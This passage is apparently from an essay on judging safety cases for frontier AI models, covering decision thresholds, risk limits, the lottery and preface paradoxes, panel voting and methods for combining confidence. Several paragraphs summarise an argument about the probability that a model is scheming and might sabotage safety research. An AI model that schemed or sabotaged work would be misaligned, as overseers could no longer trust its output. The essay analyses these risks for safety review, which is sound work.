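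This argument for delay applies only if people will learn something in the meantime. A company that postpones a release by six months with no plan for better tests loses the benefits of releasing earlier and will face the same decision with the same uncertainty.

### When evidence stops mattering

If one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, a weak test cannot change the decision. Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for choosing a cut-off on a noisy measurement, to work out how much worse one mistake has to be for this to happen.

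In this analysis, a regulator sees a test score for a new product. Harmful products tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. The regulator blocks any product that scores above a cut-off. A low cut-off blocks many harmless products, and a high one lets many harmful products through. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is

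x\* = d′/2 + ln(R)/d′.

Here x\* is measured from the average score of harmless products, and ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity d′, called discriminability, is the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations, so a higher d′ means a better test. R compares the expected costs of the two mistakes:

R = (probability of harmless × cost of wrongly blocking) / (probability of harmful × cost of wrongly allowing).

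When R is 1, the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. As the loss from wrongly allowing a product grows, R shrinks and the cut-off falls, until almost every product scores above it and the regulator may as well block the product without waiting for the result. When R is very large, almost every product scores below the cut-off, so the regulator may as well allow the product without waiting.

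Kaivanto uses these extremes to reconcile two principles that lobbyists usually set against each other. The weak precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious harm. The weak innovation principle requires regulators to take full account of what society loses when they block something useful. The two principles support immediate action at opposite ends of the scale of costs, and in the wide range between them the regulator should wait and monitor. Stricter versions of the precautionary principle require proof that no harm will occur, but under the break-even rule, requiring 100% confidence makes sense only if the harm is infinite or the benefit is zero.

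The table below quantifies "almost every product" by assuming that the regulator ignores the evidence once fewer than 1% of harmless products would pass. The middle column follows from the formula and this assumption. The last column applies the formula to the invented example, with full release and withholding as the only options. At 1% doubt, the expected loss from wrongly releasing the model is 9.99, about ten times the expected loss of 0.99 from wrongly withholding it.

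| Discriminability (d′) | Cost ratio at which evidence stops mattering | Share of harmless models that pass in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | under 0.001% |
| 1 | 17 | 3.5% |
| 2 | about 770 | 44% |
| 3 | about 97,000 | 77% |

If the test has a discriminability of 0.5, the company should withhold the model without running it. At 1, the result could change the decision, but even a harmless model would need an unusually good score to pass. At 3, most harmless models pass and only about 1% of harmful ones do. A safety case that relies on a weak test therefore gives little support for a high-stakes release, even when the model passes comfortably, and the developer would do better to improve the test than to argue about the result.

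When discriminability is zero, any difference between the expected costs determines the decision. Kaivanto thinks this could explain some of the polarisation over AI. People who don't trust the science treat every test as uninformative, so those who fear the technology want to shut it down and those who want its benefits want no restrictions. Researchers with an interest in the outcome can also lower discriminability by gaming the tests, which is another reason to worry about developers evaluating their own models.

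The analysis also supports limited release. Kaivanto discusses regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tries out a product briefly and on a small scale while a regulator watches. The small scale limits the harm a mistake can do, so evidence can still change the decision. However, Kaivanto doubts that the method suits general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all the ways people might use them, and so nobody can estimate how bad each mistake would be. A safety case reduces this difficulty by dealing with one kind of harm in one setting, although the release itself exposes the public to everything the model can do.

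### Disputed values and doubtful probabilities

All of these calculations need numbers that people will dispute. Kaivanto concedes that opposing interest groups would contest every cost in the analysis. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists some of the questions involved, such as how much to value a human life or the interests of future generations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or when nobody can quantify the harms, and both problems are central to decisions about frontier AI.

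Sensitivity analysis, varying the uncertain inputs as MacGillivray recommends, can show that some of these disputes don't matter. In the example, at 1% doubt, full release beats limited release only if the loss from a mistaken full release is below 79. Someone who puts that loss at 500 and someone who puts it at 5,000 can therefore agree to reject full release. Reviewers should spend their time instead on the loss from a mistaken limited release. The example puts it at 10, but the company should withhold the model if it is above 29.7, so an error by a factor of three would reverse the decision. Reasonable people may still disagree about whether it is 10 or 40, but they will at least know which disagreement somebody with authority must resolve.

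Very small probabilities of enormous losses are harder to deal with. Suppose that limited release could also cause a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000,000 units. If the chance of this is one in a million, the expected value of limited release falls by 1 unit, from +0.197 to −0.803. If the chance is one in ten million, the expected value falls by only 0.1, to +0.097, and limited release is still worthwhile. The right decision depends on which probability is correct, and no realistic test of a model could distinguish between the two.

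One response is to ignore any risk whose probability is below some cut-off, but Kaivanto objects that a probability that is negligible for a small loss may not be for a huge one. Some regulators do the opposite and are especially strict about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where the limit is one in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people and one in ten million for an accident that kills 100, so a tenfold increase in deaths lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold. Such limits make society's aversion to disasters explicit, but they require the developer to demonstrate an even smaller probability.

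Another response is to choose an option that does tolerably well across the range of plausible numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes Robust Decision Making, a method from climate and disaster planning in which analysts test each option against many possible futures and several measures of success. The method's usefulness for frontier AI is largely untested.

Even simple rules of this kind can give an answer without an agreed probability. Suppose that the doubt in the example could be anything from 0.05% to 5%. Wald's worst-case rule selects withholding the model, because withholding never produces a loss. The minimax-regret rule selects the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the chosen option and the one that would have been best. That option is limited release, with a largest regret of 0.215, compared with 0.5 for withholding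 and 49 for full release. Both rules reject full release, but they disagree about limited release. Their results also depend on which futures the analyst includes. If these include the catastrophe with a loss of 1,000,000 units, both rules select withholding, however improbable the catastrophe is.

### Biased estimates and harm to other people

A company that wants to release its model can look for numbers that support the decision. If it cuts its estimate of doubt from 1% to 0.05%, the value of full release in the example rises from −9.0 to +0.5, and few outsiders could prove the lower figure wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to bring in a wide range of outside assessors. They also suggest splitting a risk into steps and giving each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model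 helps with acquiring a pathogen, and another how much it helps with releasing the pathogen. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to steer the overall estimate.

Confidence thresholds are open to the same abuse, since a company can inflate its confidence until it passes. Expected utility gives the company more numbers to adjust, because it can also change the benefits and losses. But the company has to write those numbers down, where critics can attack them, whereas a company that simply accepts a claim can make the same judgements without stating them.

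The company may also do the calculation honestly but count only its own gains and losses. Suppose it keeps the whole gain of 1 from a successful release but would bear only 9 of the 999 units lost in a failure. Its own break-even doubt is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, a hundred times the figure for society. At 1% doubt, full release is worth +0.9 to the company and −9.0 to society, including the company.

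Even when the total counts everybody's losses, the option with the highest expected utility can put risk on people who get none of the benefit. A risk limit can protect them if it is treated as a constraint. The decision-maker first rules out every option that breaks the limit, then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected utility. In the example, a limit of 0.1% on the chance of losing more than 100 units would rule out full release at 1% doubt, however great its benefits, and leave limited release available. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators cap the yearly risk of death for any one person at one in a million, with separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Oil and gas facilities in the United States must meet stricter limits near places such as schools and hospitals. Safety law in several industries adds a cost-benefit test for risks that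 fall within the limits.

The disadvantage of a strict constraint is that it treats an option with a 0.11% risk completely differently from one with a 0.09% risk. That would be reasonable if people could estimate such risks accurately.

### Risk thresholds behind capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that the risks of frontier AI can't be estimated reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and nobody understands very well how the systems work or why they fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might want to misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore try to get the benefit of risk thresholds without relying too much on poor estimates.

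A company can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk of a release and comparing it with the limit, or indirectly, to decide where to put its capability thresholds. For the indirect use, it sets the limit, models how a capability could lead to harm, and looks for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the limit is a 0.1% chance per year of a major attack. The company estimates that a model at apprentice level would lead 20 more groups a year to attempt one, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success. The total is about 0.2% per year, so the company must either set the capability threshold below apprentice level or add safeguards that at least halve the risk.

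Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds. For now, they would have companies base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because testing what a model can do is more reliable than estimating the harm it will cause. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company that exceeded a risk threshold might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release.

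A risk threshold is in some ways an expected-utility calculation done in advance. Koessler and colleagues think that people should always consider benefits when they set the limit, even if a company may not appeal to them when it applies the limit. Ruling out that appeal makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable, but it also prevents the company from taking a particular model's benefits into account. If thresholds only inform decisions, the company regains some of that flexibility, but also some of the temptation to excuse a high estimate. The proposal allows a company to keep a capability threshold that seems too lenient if the capability is very beneficial or if there are good reasons to distrust the risk estimate, and a company eager to release will usually be able to find such reasons. Requiring these justifications works best as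 a safeguard when somebody outside the company judges them.

Setting the limit is difficult too. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators' limits on the acceptable probability range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The maritime industry is an exception. It worked out how much benefit should outweigh a death by looking at aviation and using company revenue as the measure of benefit. That method would not suit AI well, because revenue leaves out many benefits to society, such as advances in basic science.

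Companies must also decide what to compare a model's risk with. Many developers look at marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline such as a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that if the baseline keeps moving, each release can seem to add little risk while the total risk grows unnoticed.

Current practice falls well short of the proposal. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The framework's capability thresholds implied some tolerance, but it described its goal only in words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". The evaluation pointed out that the developer would be working with some tolerance anyway and urged it to state the level.

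### When no option passes

Developers may be unable to meet a strict limit on risk. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that they probably won't be able to make "high-assurance" safety cases for the most dangerous systems if those systems arrive soon. By high assurance he means a thorough, auditable argument that the risk of the company causing an existential catastrophe is very low, perhaps below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He is referring to systems that would outperform top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. If a company builds such systems within four years, he thinks there is less than a 20% chance that it can make this kind of safety case.

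Part of his argument concerns theft. A company would need to protect the model's files from the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, which he thinks no company is likely to manage in that time. The rest concerns scheming. Greenblatt imagines that the research goes unusually well and all the evidence about scheming looks favourable, which he considers about 15% likely. Even then, he would expect to put the chance that the model is scheming at about 3%. To get from there to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence or safeguards with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1 in favour of safety. In terms of odds,

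(3/97) × (1/13) ≈ 0.0024,

or about 0.24%. Evidence has this strength if it is 13 times as likely to appear when the model is safe as when it isn't. Safeguards that prevent a scheming model from doing harm could have the same effect if they stopped it about 12 times out of 13. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction from such safeguards would be infeasible at a price the company could afford.

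These figures are one person's judgements, and the conclusion is sensitive to the 3%. Someone more optimistic, who starts from 0.75%, needs a ratio of only about 3 to 1. The conclusion also depends on the target. Greenblatt agrees that a safety case for a 5% limit would be more feasible, though he thinks the security problem would remain. On optimistic assumptions, he thinks earlier AI systems might add the equivalent of six years of research, but most of it would come from powerful systems that might themselves be scheming, so the company would first have to show that they had not sabotaged the results.

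Greenblatt expects companies to continue without a high-assurance case, because a pause long enough to produce one would destroy their competitive position. He thinks a company notably more responsible than its rivals would often be right to continue, since it could use its systems to reduce the danger from everyone else. Stopping would satisfy a limit on the risk the company itself causes, but it might not make the world safer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 3% if a careful company continues and 4% if it stops and a careless rival takes the lead. A limit of 0.25% on total risk rules out both options and gives no basis for choosing between them, whereas expected utility favours continuing.

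Expected utility has the advantage that it can rank bad options, but the 4% in this argument is the company's own estimate of how badly its rivals would behave, and every company can make a similar estimate about the others. Koessler and colleagues warn that if risk estimates take account of competitors' expected systems, each company may act recklessly partly because it expects the rest to. A threshold that none of the company's options meets is still useful to people who have other options. A government might be able to slow down all the developers at once and bring the risk below both 3% and 4%, and it has more reason to try if it knows that the company's best option is still 12 times over the limit. A company in this position should therefore keep the limit where it is and report how far the risk exceeds it, along with its reasons for going ahead.

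## Why claims that each pass a threshold can fail together

A confidence threshold applies to one claim at a time, but the top claim of a safety case usually depends on many subclaims. A reviewer can hold every subclaim to a demanding threshold, accept them all, and still have good reason to think that at least one is false. Philosophers have studied this problem since the 1960s through two paradoxes, one about a lottery and one about the preface of a book.

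### The lottery and the preface

The philosopher Henry Kyburg introduced the lottery paradox in 1961. Suppose that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and that a person accepts any claim they are at least 99% confident in.

1. Ticket 1 has a 99.9% chance of losing, so the person accepts that it will lose.
2. The same is true of every other ticket, so the person accepts, for each one, that it will lose.
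3. If people may combine the claims they accept, the person must also accept that all 1,000 tickets will lose.
4. But the person knows that one ticket will win.

Raising the threshold does not help, because a bigger lottery brings the contradiction back. With a threshold of 99.9999%, two million tickets are enough. Douven's *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* describes the paradox as a conflict between three principles that look hard to deny. The first is that it is rational to believe a claim exactly when it is rational to be confident in it above some threshold. The second is that anyone who can rationally believe each of two claims can rationally believe both together. The third is that nobody can rationally believe a contradiction.

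*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a similar conflict without stating any probabilities. An author writes a book of many assertions and believes each one. Because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, the author also believes, and perhaps says in the preface, that at least one assertion in this book is false. These beliefs all seem reasonable, but they cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively answers that each belief is rational on its own but the whole set is not. He admits that this has a perhaps unwelcome consequence, which is that the author must change some of these beliefs to have a rational set.

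Both paradoxes can arise in a safety review. For the lottery paradox, suppose a company has released a model to 200 vetted users and learns that exactly one of them works for a criminal group. The reviewer can be 99.5% confident that any particular user is honest. If the acceptance threshold is 99%, the reviewer accepts all 200 subclaims of the form "this user is honest" and combines them into the conclusion that no user is a criminal, which the reviewer knows is false.

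The preface paradox is the more common danger, because reviewers rarely know how many errors a case contains. Suppose a reviewer accepts each of the twenty subclaims in a cyber case. Earlier cases they checked just as carefully turned out to contain mistakes, so they expect to have missed something in this one too. If the argument needs all twenty subclaims, the reviewer has accepted every part of an argument they expect to be unsound.

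### How quickly small doubts add up

If the subclaims are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all of them are true is the product of the separate confidence figures. For twenty subclaims at 99%, it is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818,

or 81.8%. At 95% each, it is only 35.8%. Subclaims that share evidence or assumptions need other formulas, but the figures for independent ones show how large the effect can be:

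| Number of subclaims | All true, at 95% each | All true, at 99% each | All true, at 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.4% | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 81.8% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 60.5% | 95.1% |

At 95%, at least one error becomes more likely than not once there are 14 subclaims. At 99%, it takes 69.

If the subclaims together guarantee the top claim, that the model is safe, then 81.8% is the least confidence the reviewer should have in it. The right figure may be higher, because a false subclaim breaks the argument but the model may still be harmless for reasons the argument leaves out. Anyone who claims a higher figure has to give those reasons.

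A fixed threshold for each subclaim also gives the developer an incentive to split doubtful claims. A subclaim with 90% confidence fails a 99% threshold. If the developer can restate it as eleven independent, equally doubtful parts, each part has about 99.05% confidence and passes, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

Doubts add up across decisions in the same way. Suppose that a company releases fifty models or major updates, and that each time the person who signs off is 99% confident in the top claim. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one sign-off was wrong is

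1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395,

or 39.5%. None of the fifty files would show this, because each contains one sign-off at 99%. To keep the chance of any wrong sign-off down to 5%, the company would need about 99.9% confidence every time. A limit on total risk has to cover many releases too. If a company spread the limit of 0.25% over its lifetime that Greenblatt suggested for existential catastrophe evenly over fifty releases, each could use only 0.005%.

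With a 39.5% chance of at least one mistake, the company should plan for a wrong sign-off, for example by keeping the ability to withdraw a model, but that chance alone is not a reason to have refused any of the releases. The expected value of fifty releases is the sum of their separate expected values, so if each was worth making, all fifty were, unless one failure makes another worse. The company can also use its record to check its confidence, as Makinson's author did. If the 99% figures were right, the chance of three or more errors in fifty releases would be only about 1.4%, so a company that found three would have good reason to think its reviewers overconfident.

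### Ways out, and what they cost a reviewer

Kyburg's own solution was to give up the rule that people may combine the claims they accept. The lottery player can then accept that each ticket will lose without accepting that they all will. Losing the rule is a serious problem for a safety reviewer, because a safety case is meant to combine subclaims into a top claim. A reviewer who accepted all twenty subclaims would still have to judge separately whether they are likely to be true together. *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012), by the inventor of the preface paradox, partly restores the rule in a "lossy" form and looks for criteria for when a person may reasonably keep an inconsistent set of beliefs. A reviewer would naturally use a lossy rule by combining a few claims freely and becoming more cautious as the number grows.

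Another option is to accept only claims that are nearly certain. The more subclaims a case has, the more confidence each one needs. With twenty independent subclaims, 95% confidence that all are true requires 99.74% confidence in each, and 99.9% confidence that all are true requires 99.995% in each. Few claims about what an AI model can do or how attackers will behave could justify that much confidence. A reviewer who insisted on it would reject almost every case, or come under pressure to record figures that the evidence does not support.

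The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief keeps the combination rule but restricts what people may accept. Everything a person accepts, taken as one combined claim, must stay above a chosen probability of at least one half, whatever new information arrives that is compatible with that claim. In the lottery, "ticket 1 will lose" fails this test because the player might learn that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, which would lower confidence in the claim from 99.9% to 50%.

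The theory can give very different results for small differences in confidence. Suppose that a reviewer has twenty independent subclaims and the chosen level is 50%. At 99% confidence in each, the reviewer may accept all twenty together, because their combined probability is 81.8% and no information compatible with all of them can lower it. At 95% each, the reviewer cannot accept any. They cannot accept all twenty because the combined probability is only 35.8%. If they accept only some, an audit might find that exactly one of two subclaims, one accepted and one left out, is false, which would lower confidence in the accepted subclaim to 50%.

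Stability is an attractive requirement for a safety case, because a conclusion that one ambiguous test result could overturn is a poor basis for planning. But a level of one half is far too low for dangerous systems. At a level of 95%, the reviewer could accept the twenty subclaims only if they were more than 95% likely to all be true, which again takes about 99.74% confidence in each. The theory also gives different answers depending on how finely a person divides the possibilities. Someone who asks only whether ticket 1 will win may accept that it will lose, while someone who asks which ticket will win may not. Levi's rule for acceptance had the same weakness.

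The remaining option is to stop accepting claims and work with their probabilities instead. The lottery player can then consistently be 99.9% confident that each ticket will lose and certain that they will not all lose. The reviewer tells the decision-maker that the probability of all twenty subclaims being true is 81.8%. However, somebody has to estimate the probability of every subclaim and how the subclaims depend on each other, often with little evidence for either. Staff also need some settled assumptions for their daily work, as Bratman's account of acceptance suggests.

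If the confidence figures stay on record, engineers can treat a subclaim about monitoring logs as settled while they design an alarm, and whoever judges the top claim can still take into account the remaining doubt about it. The paradoxes arise when people discard many small doubts and then combine the claims.

### How courts handle the same problem

A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to prove several elements, such as, in a negligence case, that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. The usual standard of proof is "more likely than not", or above 50%. *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) describes a plaintiff who proves two independent elements to 60% each. The chance that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and a third element at 60% would bring it down to 21.6%. The plaintiff wins if the jury applies the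 standard to each element separately, even though the whole claim is probably false, but loses if the jury applies it to the whole claim. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. Allen and Lively (2004) point out in *Burdens of Persuasion in Civil Cases* that a finding of liability is mistaken if the jury is wrong about any element.

Schwartz and Sober think the problem largely disappears if proving each element is necessary for a win but not sufficient. A claim that needs every element cannot be more probable than its weakest one, so the jury can reject it as soon as one element falls short. On their account, a claim whose elements all pass must still meet the standard as a whole.

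Schwartz and Sober also surveyed pattern jury instructions, the model wording that a jurisdiction provides for its judges. They found that 11 of 47 jurisdictions in civil cases, and 15 of 45 in criminal cases, direct the jury to find for the plaintiff or convict once each element meets the standard of proof. In the District of Columbia, for instance, a jury must find for the plaintiff in a negligence case if the plaintiff proves each of three elements. The other jurisdictions allow or require a judgement on the whole claim, although verdict forms with a separate answer for each element can make the difference less clear.

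Other legal scholars defend the element-by-element approach. *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* argues that a jury finds partial truths, not the chance that a fact will turn out to be completely true. For partial truths, the whole claim is as likely as its least likely element, so if every element passes the threshold, the whole claim does too. This rule might suit a question of degree, such as how careless a driver was. It would be a bad rule for safety case subclaims that are simply true or false. Applied to the lottery, it would give a 99.9% likelihood that every ticket loses.

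*Conjunction and Aggregation* suggests that requiring many jurors to agree can make up for not multiplying the probabilities of a claim's elements. When a verdict needs a large majority or unanimity, the typical juror is likely to be more confident than the last one persuaded. If the least convinced juror puts each of two independent elements at 60% but the typical juror puts each at 80%, the typical juror's figure for the whole claim is 64%, which meets the civil standard. A safety panel that required unanimity might gain a similar margin, but nobody would know how large it was, and it would be small if the reviewers had similar training and had all read the same evidence from the developer.

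It is unclear how much harm the conjunction problem does in court. Schwartz and Sober know of no empirical study suggesting that juries give verdicts to undeserving claimants because of it. They also note that the elements of a claim often depend on one another, which narrows the gap between the probability of each element and the probability of all of them together. A safety case may have many more subclaims than a lawsuit has elements, so the gap could be larger. Their solution is easy to copy in a company's review form, which could require a judgement on each subclaim and then a separate judgement on whether all of them are likely to be true together.

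### When a panel votes

A panel can run into a related problem even if none of its members has any doubts. Suppose that three reviewers vote on the two subclaims and the top claim of the cyber case:

| | Conventional attacks: no significant help | Novel attacks: no risk | Top claim: no unacceptable cyber risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Reviewer B | Accept | Reject | Reject |
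| Reviewer C | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Majority | Accept | Accept | Reject |

A panel of three reviewers can accept each of two subclaims by two votes to one and still reject the conclusion that follows from them, even though each reviewer is consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges, where it can decide who wins. With three subclaims the conflict can be sharper. In one of List and Pettit's examples, workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. A majority agrees that the danger is serious, that the measure would work and that the cost is bearable, yet every worker opposes giving up the pay rise, because each rejects a different premise. A safety panel that voted only on subclaims could likewise approve a release that all its members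 opposed.

List and Pettit prove that the difficulty extends beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that work for any combination of consistent individual views, treat all members alike, and give the same verdict on any two claims with the same pattern of votes. No such procedure can always give the group a set of verdicts that is complete and consistent and includes everything that follows from it.

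A panel therefore has to relax one of these requirements. It can discuss the case until its members' views are close enough for majority voting to work, although discussion may not bring them together. Or it can let one person decide, as companies do when they name someone to sign off. That person can reach consistent verdicts but still faces the preface paradox.

The panel can also require a larger majority. List and Pettit report that a group voting on k claims, counting a claim and its denial as one, avoids contradictions if it accepts only claims supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members. For twenty subclaims and a top claim, k is 21, so any panel of up to 21 people would have to be unanimous. They warn that groups with such rules often cannot decide anything. Indecision is less of a problem in a safety review, where the system counts as unsafe by default, but one stubborn or badly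 informed member could then block a useful release.

The simplest choice is whether reviewers vote on the subclaims or on the top claim. When the argument needs every subclaim, a vote on the top claim is at least as strict, because any reviewer who accepts the top claim on the strength of the argument also accepts every subclaim. A majority for the top claim therefore guarantees a majority for each subclaim, but majorities for all the subclaims don't guarantee one for the top claim. A vote on the top claim can be less strict when the case relies on backup safeguards, any one of which would be enough. If one of three reviewers trusts only the first safeguard, another only the second, and the third neither, a majority accepts that the model has an adequate safeguard, but no single safeguard has majority support.

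List and Pettit's theorem does not say which vote is more often right, and a simple calculation suggests that it depends on which error matters more. Suppose that three reviewers each judge any subclaim correctly 80% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and accept the top claim only if they accept both subclaims. The chance that the panel approves the case is then:

| Actual state of the two subclaims | Voting on subclaims | Voting on the top claim |
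|---|---|---|
| Both true | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| One false | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Both false | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Voting on the subclaims approves more sound cases than voting on the top claim, but also more unsound ones. For a dangerous system, where wrongful approval does far more harm than wrongful refusal, voting on the top claim is usually better. In practice, the reviewers may all rely on the same tests, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, which would make either vote less of an improvement on a single reviewer's judgement.

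A panel could avoid choosing by averaging its members' probabilities instead of counting votes. The averages will be consistent with one another if each member's figures are, and if each member's weight stays the same from claim to claim. Applying a threshold to each average separately would bring back the lottery paradox, so the panel would have to report the averages themselves. If it does vote, it should record how each member voted on every subclaim as well as on the top claim. Without that record, a developer whose case failed in the first example would learn only that a majority accepted each subclaim and a majority rejected the conclusion, not that Reviewer B wanted better evidence about novel attacks and Reviewer C about conventional ones.

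## Methods for combining confidence up an argument

A reviewer who records a confidence figure for every subclaim needs a rule for combining those figures into one for the top claim. Multiplying them works when the argument needs every subclaim and the errors are independent. But subclaims can support a conclusion in other ways, as when two different tests for the same fault justify more confidence together than either does alone.

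Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, now has different rules for combining confidence from different kinds of support. Its users judge whether the argument is logically sound before they calculate confidence.

### Soundness first

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, treat a safety case as an informal proof. If a step's subclaims and sideclaim are true, the claim above them must be true. They do not allow steps in which the subclaims merely suggest the conclusion, because they think such a step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim, and the gap could hide a safety flaw.

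The proof has to start from evidence, which is never certain. An assessor therefore separates what a test measured from what it is supposed to show. "The model solved two of 40 hacking exercises" is a measurement, while "the model cannot bring a non-expert up to apprentice level" is the useful claim. The assessor then asks how much the evidence adds. One measure, which Bloomfield and Rushby credit to Keynes, is

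log₁₀ [P(claim, given the evidence) / P(claim beforehand)].

On one measure of the weight of evidence, a rise in an assessor's confidence from 50% to 90% scores 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider lukewarm. A rise from 89% to 90% scores only 0.005, although the final confidence is the same. Another measure compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false, which exposes a test that a dangerous model would also pass. If the evidence is weighty enough, the assessor accepts the useful claim.

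Assessors and developers also look for defeaters. A defeater leaves the claim it challenges, and every claim above it, unsupported until someone deals with the defeater. The developer can refute it, change the system or the argument, or list it as a residual doubt. Residual doubts must pose little risk individually and together. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 10 unresolved warnings from a program that checks code might be tolerable, but 100 might not.

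Bloomfield and Rushby want the whole case to be "indefeasible", meaning that the assessors are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. Some doubts may remain, as long as they would not change the outcome. They want such a demanding standard partly to keep out hidden gaps and partly because it tells developers and assessors when they can stop. The standard resembles Leitgeb's requirement that an accepted claim should remain probable whatever one learns, except that people judge indefeasibility without a formula and consider only credible information.

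Assurance 2.0 is an acceptance method with a probabilistic supplement. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes soundness as a yes-or-no measurement. Remaining doubts about each accepted claim do not affect that verdict, so it is vulnerable to the lottery paradox. The probabilities take those doubts into account, but assessors calculate them only for cases they have already judged sound.

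Bloomfield and Rushby want probabilities because an argument is either sound or not, with no degrees in between. If a developer replaces thorough tests with cheaper ones, the argument may remain sound even though everyone has less confidence in its conclusion. A company can use the probabilities to decide where to save effort, so they suggest them mainly for less critical systems and for judging residual doubts. In an expected-utility calculation, however, probabilities matter most for the most critical systems, because a small difference in doubt can reverse the decision when a mistake would be catastrophic.

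The logical part is also hard to apply to frontier AI models. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for these models. Barrett and colleagues found a related difficulty when they applied the method to the cyber case, which relies on monitoring to catch novel attacks. Doubts about the monitoring remain, and assessing the risk from those doubts means estimating the harm from attacks that nobody can yet describe. A reviewer could hardly be confident, then, that no credible discovery would change the decision. A company that applied the standard strictly might never approve a powerful model. If a company did approve models regularly, it might be using a looser idea of "credible" than Bloomfield and Rushby intended.

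### The product and the sum of doubts

Until 2025, Assurance 2.0 offered two formulas for an argument step. The first multiplies the confidence figures of the subclaims and the sideclaim:

confidence in parent = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

The second adds up the doubts:

doubt in parent ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

The product assumes that the claims are independent, or that each figure is conditional on the other claims being true. The sum of doubts does not assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues say it does. The chance that at least one claim is false can never exceed the sum of the claims' individual chances of being false, however the claims are related. The sum therefore gives the lowest confidence in the parent that is consistent with the figures.

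Barrett and colleagues applied both formulas to part of the cyber case, the claim that a novel kind of attack would be detected and the model taken offline within seven days. The claim has three stages. Each has an illustrative confidence figure based on its evidence and a sideclaim about that evidence, such as that a shutdown drill was realistic.

| Stage | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
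|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Take the model offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

A seventh component is the sideclaim that nobody delays between one stage and the next, at 80%. The product of all seven is

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.80 ≈ 0.17,

or 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the other formula guarantees nothing at all, and the confidence could be as low as zero.

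Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven components are equally doubtful and their doubts are added, each can have a doubt of at most 5%/7, or about 0.71%, so each needs 99.286% confidence. If the confidences are multiplied instead, each needs to be the seventh root of 0.95, or 99.270%. Under both formulas, each component needs about 99.3% confidence, and the seven together are only a fragment of the case. They think this would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the claims, because so many social and technical factors are involved and nobody fully understands frontier AI systems.

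Bloomfield and Rushby themselves pointed out another defect in the formulas, which is that the result depends only on the figures at the bottom of the argument and not on how the argument connects them. If the developer deletes the stage about revising the safety case, the product rises from 17% to 21.5%, although the argument is worse. The logical check should catch this deletion, because the remaining subclaims no longer imply the conclusion. But adding a second, independent test of the monitoring lowers the figure, because the formula counts the test as one more thing that could be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore warned readers to use the figures only to compare arguments and not to rely on their absolute values.

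### The revision of December 2025

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either formula for general use. Their new method starts from the reason a step has several subclaims. They picture all the ways the parent claim could be false as an area on a page. Each subclaim rules out part of that area, and confidence in the parent claim depends on how much the subclaims rule out together.

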